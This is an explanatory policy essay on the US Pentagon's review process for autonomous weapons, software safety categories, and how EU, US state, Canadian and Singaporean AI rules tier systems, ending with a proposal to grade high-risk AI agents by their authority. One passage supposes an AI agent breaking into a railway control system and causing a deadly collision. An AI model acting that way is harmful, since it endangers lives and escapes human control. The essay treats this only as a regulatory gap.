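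The military service that develops a weapon is responsible for submitting it for senior review. If the service decides the weapon is exempt, the Pentagon's purchasing rules are supposed to require a written record of that decision before development and again before fielding (making the weapon available for real operations). A working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when asked. As with the EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory systems, the organisation that first decides whether the exemption applies would benefit from it.

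### Two approvals

Three officials must each approve the weapon before development, and three must do so again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
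| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, procedures and training allow this |
| Control of an attack | The weapon will stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask its operator; the plan for using it accounts for risks to non-targets | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off |
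| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes in the environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy actions | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |
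| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles for AI | The weapon's use of AI will follow them |

The early approval is valuable because officials can reject a weapon before the department has spent most of the money. Basic research and early designs need no approval, but a prototype does if troops will use it in operations.

None of these criteria has a numerical pass mark. Testing plans must aim for a "sufficient standard" given the possible consequences, and the Pentagon has deliberately left "appropriate" human judgment flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the right amount of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. People can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. The directive calls for research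 on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but does not set any.

### New versions and urgent needs

A new version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside what officials approved. If they approved a drone for attacking radars in a desert, for example, the Navy would probably need a new approval to use it against ships. It is harder to judge whether retraining the drone's neural network on a few hundred more desert images requires a new review, because every weight may change while the drone's job stays the same.

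Smaller changes still require testing. After a weapon's initial operational tests, testers must check that later changes have not weakened its critical safety features. They also identify and test any new operating states, such as an added search mode. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, they may have to repeat operational tests on the whole weapon.

This works well for software whose modes were explicitly defined by engineers. A retrained network could keep the same search, track and attack modes but start mistaking buses for armoured vehicles. The general duty to test every change would still apply, but a list of modes would not help testers decide what to check.

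The U.S. Department of Defense also wants engineers to be able to reprogram a weapon's algorithms quickly with new data, so they can correct unintended behaviour. If engineers can retrain a network overnight but need three weeks to test it, commanders will have to choose between using a weapon with a known fault and using a correction that hasn't been tested.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews can request a waiver, so an official who favours a weapon could seek one when a colleague might object. The waiver covers the two approvals and their criteria, but the weapon must still be tested and its legality reviewed. The directive does not define an urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver.

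### One drone under both schemes

MIL-STD-882E sets how much work each software function requires, while the directive applies a single threshold to the whole weapon. Three senior officials must approve any weapon above that threshold, even if all the engineering work is complete.

Suppose the Army wants a drone that flies to a chosen area, looks for enemy armoured vehicles and dives on any it finds. A neural network recognises the vehicles. An operator watches on video and has 20 seconds to stop each dive, using a separate radio and cut-off circuit.

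Under the directive, this weapon is autonomous because it selects its own targets. It is also operator-supervised, but it isn't exempt, because it attacks with explosives and isn't used for defense. It therefore needs both approvals.

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers start from a hazard, such as the drone diving on an ambulance, which has catastrophic severity. The operator has time to stop the dive with independent equipment, so the targeting function is in category 2, semi-autonomous. Together, the severity and category give the function a criticality index of 1. Engineers can't complete the required analysis of the neural network, so they record a high risk, which the Army's acquisition executive must accept before anyone is exposed to it.

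Small changes to the design or the mission affect the two schemes differently:

| Version of the drone | Label in the directive | Senior review | Control category of the targeting software | Criticality index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunts vehicles, and the operator can stop it | Autonomous | Yes | 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 |
| Defends a staffed base against enemy drones, and the operator can stop it | Autonomous | No | 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 |
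| Chases a vehicle that the operator selected, and nobody can stop it | Semi-autonomous | No | 1 Autonomous | 1 |
| Chases a selected vehicle, but its warhead stays unarmed until the operator confirms the target and two separate circuits agree | Semi-autonomous | No | 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 |

The labels conflict because the directive considers who chose the target, while the control category depends on what could stop an error. The most worrying case is the drone that nobody can recall, which might lose the selected vehicle behind some trees and lock on to a fire engine instead. The drone would require the most demanding level of engineering work but not senior review.

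A drone used to defend a base is exempt from senior review, but it needs just as much engineering work because it could still hit a friendly helicopter. A drone is also exempt if its operator chooses each target, even if the operator simply accepts whatever the screen highlights.

### What lies outside the review

The directive treats AI differently from the rest of a weapon. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements". For AI, the equivalent duty is to work with the chief digital and AI officer on testable requirements for the department's ethical principles, such as making AI traceable and governable. AI must still be rigorously tested for whether it is robust "according to design requirements", but for a neural network those requirements may omit the most important cases.

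The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, even those that operate autonomously. An AI agent that broke into a railway's control system and caused a collision could kill more people than a drone, but its developers would not need senior review. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons.

Targeting software may therefore escape review if it only recommends whom to attack. A book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by Just Security, revealed that the US military had used AI for targeting through its Maven Smart System since at least 2019. If officers tend to defer to such a system, it can in effect select targets even though the missiles that hit them remain semi-autonomous.

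CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring much of this software under review, but it would also make reviews harder, because one chain may contain dozens of programs from different suppliers, and any of them could change after approval.

### What is known of its use

By 2019, seven years after the first directive, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through senior review. The services may have avoided building weapons that needed it, fitted their designs to the exemptions, or gone through reviews in secret. Outsiders can't tell which, so the record doesn't show whether the review stops bad weapons.

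The 2023 revision did not make the record much clearer. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone or would go through the process. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about this. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that senior officials had not confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

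Congress should know more than the public. The defense secretary must report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and must tell them within 30 days about changes to the directive. A law for fiscal year 2026 also requires that Congress be notified of waivers. These reports can show whether the Pentagon often waives the policy, but they come too late to replace a careful review.

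### Critics and defenders

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers "appropriate levels of human judgment" too weak and wants a requirement for meaningful human control. It also objects that the directive binds only one department, whose leaders can waive it. The directive is easier to change than a law or a treaty. But "meaningful" could be as vague as "appropriate" unless a treaty specified what operators must know and how much time they must have.

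Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, has presented it as a process for considering new weapons carefully without deciding in advance to build or ban them. Michael Horowitz, who later ran the aircraft experiment with Kahn, defended the 2023 revision while he was a Pentagon official. He said it set requirements but did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

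The directive's defenders have a good case for flexibility. A gun that shoots at incoming missiles over an empty sea needs less human involvement than a drone searching a town, and a single rule would be too strict for the gun or too loose for the drone. Their argument gives less support to the claim that the review process protects civilians, because the Pentagon has published no example of a weapon that reviewers rejected or changed.

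A clear process can also make approval easier. According to another Breaking Defense article, the 2023 flow chart and working group turned a vague review into a procedure that programmes could follow. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association took this as a "green light" for commanders and project managers. Easier approval isn't necessarily a fault, since people may avoid a review that nobody knows how to complete.

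### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. Annual reviews make sense when AI capabilities change within months, but the same order also required the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have been published by early December.

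Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace in a letter to the defense secretary. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgment. DefenseScoop reports that he warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an ally might withdraw American access to its bases after an accident, which would give enemies a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing one.

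The definitions also matter to companies that supply AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded with coercive measures. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that Trump's order requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. The order also makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for how the military uses AI. Senior review would then be one of the few places where someone outside a weapon's programme could refuse it.

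### Putting the review into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the review into the annual defence bill, which would stop the Pentagon from abolishing it by directive. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would also require records of how weapons select targets, a way for people to intervene, and a repository of failures and near misses. It would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

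Much of the text follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Their bill would make the under secretary for research and engineering the only official who verifies a weapon before development and again before fielding, the second time after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretaries for policy and acquisition would no longer have a vote. A single reviewer is quicker and easier to hold responsible, but nobody else could block a weapon.

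Coons and Reed would also divide weapons into two levels, according to whether a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or a moderate to high risk. The review they describe is the same at both levels, although the division resembles a step towards graded assurance. Each verification would last three years, whereas approvals under the directive have no fixed expiry date. But a model could change many times in that period, and substantially similar variants would share the original's verification.

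The bill adds an exemption for a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, if the defense secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days. The exemption is reasonable in principle, because a tired operator can make a weapon less safe. But the secretary's finding would require a fair comparison under realistic conditions, which is harder to produce than a commitment to monitor the weapon.

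The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would close more of the gaps. It would require an under secretary, the vice chairman or someone more senior to approve in writing AI that supports lethal targeting, autonomous weapons and certain cyber operations. The official would first have to ensure that the department had tested the system and documented its known limitations and how it can fail.

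The House draft did not strengthen human oversight requirements, according to *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* by ARI, an advocacy group that favours such requirements. Congress was still working on the annual defence bill in early December 2026, so the Senate committee's text was not yet law.

### New organisations

The Pentagon is also reorganising the people who buy and test autonomous weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems in July 2026. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with some of the powers of a military service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin work by October 2027, and that Hegseth could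 delegate existing powers to it if Congress passes no legislation.

The 2023 directive applies to the whole department, so the new command's weapons would still need approval. But the directive assigns the duty to submit weapons for review to the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. If the new command develops its own weapons, the Pentagon would have to add it to that list.

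Testing could also become less independent. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, says that the Senate bill would make the commander of a proposed robotics command the main operational test authority for autonomous systems. A commander under orders to field drones quickly would also be responsible for finding their faults. The committee's text would give the Pentagon's separate test office new duties, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. Senior reviewers may not realise what is missing from less thorough test reports.

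### What senior approval could add to civil AI

Engineers can complete every task that a criticality index requires without asking whether anyone should build the system. Suppose a hospital group wants an AI agent to decide which patients get intensive care beds. Tests can show how often the agent follows the hospital's rules, but not whether those rules are fair or whether patients should have a right to a human decision. Senior executives can consider those questions, and they have the authority to reject the proposal.

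An approval before development would also let the group reject the agent before staff had reorganised their work around it. A second approval would let executives compare the finished agent with what its developers promised. The people who sign should include someone responsible for patients and someone responsible for technology, since they have different reasons to reject an agent.

Senior approval can't make up for missing evidence, because a test report supports the same conclusions whoever signs it. Three executives who read the same report may disagree about how much risk to accept, but all three will miss a fault that the tests did not reveal.

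Senior people also have little time. If the group has 200 agents and each changes once a month, approving every change means 2,400 approvals a year. An executive with two hours a week for this has less than three minutes for each. If only ten agents need senior review, and each has two substantial changes a year, the executive has about five hours per review.

The hospital should therefore require senior review for any function that could kill someone and whose errors nobody can reliably stop, even if a person formally makes the final choice. The drone that nobody can recall avoids senior review because a person formally makes that choice, and the intensive care agent could avoid it too if a doctor had to click "confirm". As with the certificates proposed for AI agents, a substantial change to the agent should void the approval.

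## What the tiers in AI regulation measure

A hospital can require senior approval for any AI function that could kill someone without anyone being able to stop it. Lawmakers have mostly sorted AI systems by other variables, such as their use, the computing power used to train them and the size of their developer. A system's authority over outcomes appears in several of their rules, but it seldom determines the system's tier.

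### Area of use in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are in the next tier, followed by systems such as chatbots, whose makers must tell people they are dealing with AI. The remaining systems have no requirements. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when it proposed the Act, that these would make up 85% of all AI systems.

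Outside regulated products, a system can be high-risk only if its intended purpose is on the list in Annex III, which the European Commission describes as exhaustive. The list covers a program that only ranks job applicants, but not an agent that trades a company's savings unsupervised. All high-risk systems must meet the same basic requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, logs and human oversight.

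The European Union's amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed these duties to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for products. It exempts systems that predate these deadlines unless their designs later change significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Suppose an electricity company installs an agent in 2027 that recommends which power lines to switch off for repairs, and in 2029 lets it operate the switches. It is unclear whether this wider permission counts as a design change, although it could immediately change the agent's defence category.

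A high-risk AI system's authority affects how much supervision it needs. The law, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people in charge must be able to override the system's output and stop the system safely. When AI identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical trait, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. For other uses, Article 14 doesn't specify how much oversight is commensurate.

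The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, similarly advises more formal and robust oversight for riskier automated decisions. When the Commission amends the high-risk list, the European Union also requires it to consider a system's authority, including how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. But the Commission uses these factors to decide whether a whole type of use belongs on the list, not to distinguish one company's agent from another's.

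### Training compute and company size

The AI Act's upper tier for general-purpose models covers those with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens (pieces of text)

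100 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens: 9 × 10²⁴
1 trillion weights, 20 trillion tokens: 1.2 × 10²⁶

The first model is just below the European threshold and the second is far above it.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Its criteria include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, which the Commission says can be decisive. These are features of the model, but a customer may give it far more or far less access than its developer expected.

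Since August 2025, developers of models in this tier have had to manage systemic risks. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires developers to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This resembles the Pentagon's practice of naming who may accept a risk, but under the code everyone named works for the developer.

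California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above it have more duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

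California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and gives developers 15 days to report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours. Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large developers, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the state's main addition to the other two laws. Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

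Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford an audit but a poor measure of danger. A company with revenue of $400 million has fewer duties than a larger rival with an identical model. A model's authority doesn't affect its tier. The catastrophic risks that California requires developers to consider include serious crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but whether a model could commit them doesn't change its tier.

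### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government grades systems that help make administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only support a decision, so a department can't avoid the rules by describing its software as advisory.

The department grades its own system with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points. Questions about impact are worth up to 52 and include how long the decision lasts and whether it can be reversed.

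The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the duties for each level. At Levels I and II, the system may decide alone, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. A department's most senior civil servant must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV one. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* adds that at least one expert must review systems at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV.

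Canada therefore largely reverses the order of the defence scheme, in which engineers grade software by how much authority it has. A Canadian department uses the grade to limit the software's authority. Limiting authority could protect people better than extra testing would, provided that the official really makes the decision.

The scoring has two weaknesses. If a department earns at least 80% of the points on 41 questions about safeguards, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose its system scores 88 points:

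without the deduction: 88/169 = 52%, Level III
with the deduction: (0.85 × 88)/169 = 44%, Level II

Good answers about consultation, privacy and data quality can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision. The defence scheme also lowers the grade when safeguards are in place, but only if they can stop the hazard.

Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that buys a secretive vendor's product may therefore get a lower level than one that knows its system well. Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can at least question them.

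### Limits on agents and dangerous capabilities

Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents addresses authority most directly. It has no fixed tiers, but its first step is to assess an agent's risks and limit its powers, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. The other three steps are to make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls and train users. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Two companies could therefore set very different limits for the same agent and both say they had followed the framework.

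AI companies' safety frameworks grade models by dangerous capability. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability needed sufficient safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needed them during development too. OpenAI tested its own models and decided their levels.

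This table compares the schemes:

| Scheme | What raises the tier | What a higher tier adds | Who assigns it | Where authority appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU high-risk systems | Area of use | Risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight | The provider, subject to correction by authorities | In the amount of oversight |
| EU models with systemic risk | Capability, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Management of systemic risks | The law's presumption, or the Commission | As one criterion for individual designations |
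| Canada's directive | Questionnaire score | Expert review, a human final decision, senior approval | The department | As a limit at the top two levels |
| US state laws | Training above 10²⁶ operations, then revenue above $500 million | Published safety frameworks and, in Illinois, annual audits | The developer's compute and revenue figures | Not in the tier |
| Singapore's framework | No fixed tiers | Voluntary controls suited to the agent | The organisation using the agent | In the limits on the agent's powers |
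| Company frameworks | Dangerous capability | Stronger safeguards | The company | Rarely |
| Defence scheme | Control category and severity | Deeper analysis and testing | The programme's engineers | In the control category |

### Why capability matters without authority

A newly trained model on an isolated computer has no authority, so a law based only on authority would require nothing of its developer. But a thief could connect stolen weights to any account they controlled, and users can misuse even a model without tools. The developer therefore needs to secure the model well and test it for dangerous capabilities before any customer decides what it may do.

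Customers can also use a model for a more dangerous purpose than its developer planned. DLA Piper (2026) says organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because people could use them for anything. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the classification depends on the purpose the provider intended. A customer that turns another company's system into a high-risk one legally becomes its provider.

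The original provider must then provide technical documents and access for testing, and disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes. This is close to what McDermid and colleagues propose for hazard analysis. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the electricity company could lose the information it most needs because of one sentence in the terms of use. It may still get some of that information by contract, because a separate rule requires suppliers of models and other components to agree in writing what help they will give.

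### What compute misses

Suppose the electricity company's agent uses the smaller model from the calculation above, at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and can cut power to a district. Another company uses the larger model to draft advertisements. All the compute thresholds put the advertising model in a higher tier, although a mistake by the electricity agent could kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home.

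Compute also stays the same when a company gives its agent a new password or removes a safety check. Once a company has trained a model, using it more carefully doesn't lower its tier. If the law graded agents by their authority, the electricity company could lower its agent's grade by adding equipment that rejects dangerous commands.

Compute has practical advantages, though, because developers can estimate it before training starts and there are few models to check. It is most useful for deciding which models need testing for dangerous capabilities, although the Commission has to revise its threshold as developers learn to build more capable models with the same compute.

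### An authority grade for high-risk systems

The EU could keep its high-risk list and give each system on it one of three authority grades. Every provider would still have the existing duties, whatever its system's grade. The grades would set specific requirements for the commensurate oversight that Article 14 mandates.

| Grade | What the electricity agent may do | Additional evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
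| Advises | Recommend switching a line off, while operators decide using their own instruments | Drills with planted errors, showing how often operators catch bad advice |
| Acts with a check | Operate switches, while separate equipment blocks any command that would overload a line | Trials showing that the equipment stops dangerous commands in time, even if the agent fails |
| Acts without a check | Operate switches with nothing to stop a mistake | Representative tests showing that serious errors are rarer than a limit set by the regulator, and an outside assessor's review |

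At every grade, the company would also list what the agent's accounts allow it to do, so that the grade reflects the authority the agent actually has.

The provider would state the highest grade for which it had evidence. The electricity company would then grade its own installation, because only it knows which accounts the agent has and how its control room works. If the company wanted a higher grade than the provider supported, it would have to produce the missing evidence. The national regulator could overrule either.

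### Under-reporting authority

The company would have a reason to report too low a grade. It could describe the agent by its intended role and leave out permissions it claims the agent never uses, or count an operator who approves everything as a check on the agent. It could also widen the agent's permissions after the inspector left.

A less obvious method is to have the agent only write recommendations and an ordinary script carry out each one. The Commission's draft treats several AI systems that work together as one, but a script isn't an AI system, so it is unclear whether that principle would apply. A law on authority should count anything that automatically acts on the agent's output.

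A regulator could start with the records of the company's account system, which show what the agent can do, whatever the company calls it. Inspectors could then try a dangerous command on a test copy of the control system and see what stops it. Logs would show how many commands ran without human action, and planted errors would show whether operators were really checking. The law should give any unknown permission the highest grade, the opposite of Canada's rule.

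Some of the necessary powers already exist. The 2026 amendment lets the EU's AI Office enter business premises, examine records, order companies to give access to their AI systems and appoint outside experts. It can also fine companies for misleading answers. These powers cover systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. They don't cover critical infrastructure, so national authorities would have to inspect the electricity company. Some of those authorities may lack the staff to do so.

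How many inspections the regulator needs depends on the fine. If under-reporting saves a company an amount c, and the company faces a fine F if caught, then the chance of being caught, q, must satisfy:

q × F > c

Suppose honest reporting would cost a company €600,000 in extra tests. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million for breaches of high-risk duties, or up to 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company if that is more. With a €15 million fine, a 4% chance of being caught is enough to cancel out the saving from skipping the tests. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). That fine would need a 60% chance of detection to cancel out a $600,000 saving, which might be possible with annual audits but not with occasional inspections. Regulators rarely impose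 the maximum, so the chance of detection would have to be higher in both cases.

### When nobody can produce the evidence

Suppose the regulator wants to know that the agent, acting without a check, makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 severe storms. Showing this would take about 30,000 storms without an error, or 1,500 years if the region has 20 a year. The company can simulate storms, but then it has to show that the agent behaves the same way in real ones.

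The regulator could prohibit the top grade until better evidence exists. This is less drastic than banning a model, because the company can still use the agent with an independent check. The AI Act now has a ban that works similarly. From 2 December 2026, providers may not sell AI that can readily make sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards. Systems intended for that purpose are banned whatever their safeguards.

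Prohibiting an agent can also do harm if the people it would replace make more mistakes. Suppose human operators make a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 routine switching decisions, and the agent has made none in 6,000 representative tests. The company can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 1 in 2,000. Over 10,000 decisions a year, people would make about ten errors and the agent probably fewer than five. A ban based on a limit of 1 in 10,000 would keep the less reliable operators in charge. The regulator should consider who would otherwise do the job, and set separate limits for routine work and storms.

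A waiver would let the company use the agent in an emergency, such as a cyberattack that disables the control room. It should expire after a few days, since a company that has dismissed its operators may otherwise claim that the emergency has not ended.

The third choice is for someone to accept the risk formally, as senior officials do in the defence scheme. An electricity company's chief executive would be the wrong person, because the company would keep the savings while its customers suffered the blackouts. A public authority could accept the risk on their behalf, publish its reasons and set a date to reconsider them. Canada's Treasury Board already has a comparable role in approving Level IV systems.

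Governments may also postpone the requirement. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the EU's delay gives its standards bodies time to write the technical standards that companies will use to show compliance. Meanwhile, companies can keep using the systems without the new protections. Setting tiers before the standards exist also causes problems. According to openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on Canada's directive told Parliament that people were looking for the standard they had to meet and nobody had developed one.

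For the electricity agent, the regulator should prohibit the top grade by default and allow small trials. The AI Act already permits real-world tests of Annex III systems before they go on the market. The company could start with a few lines whose failure wouldn't cut anyone off, while a crew stood by to reverse each command. After successful trials, the regulator would allow the agent more freedom for routine switching, but might never do so for storms.

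### Whether the extra grade is worth the trouble

The best argument for an authority grade is that Article 14 already requires oversight to match a system's autonomy. Without grades, each company decides what this means and may learn only after an accident that the regulator disagrees. Grades would also reward companies for building independent checks, which can prevent harm even when the model performs poorly.

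The most serious objection is that the grade would bring back the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, because the electricity company could use one to avoid the cost of proving that its agent is reliable. Keeping the existing duties at every grade limits this saving, and drills with planted errors should expose a reviewer who approves everything, but a company could still train its staff to pass the drills.

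Another objection is the amount of work. A regulator can keep track of 30 large models, but there may be thousands of installations to grade. If grading each of 20,000 high-risk systems took two days, companies would need 40,000 working days, or about 180 years of one person's work, before regrading anything. Much of that work would go into systems that can only produce text for someone to read. Lawmakers could start with agents whose accounts allow irreversible actions in Annex III areas, and leave the duties that apply to other systems unchanged until regulators know how long it takes to check a grade.
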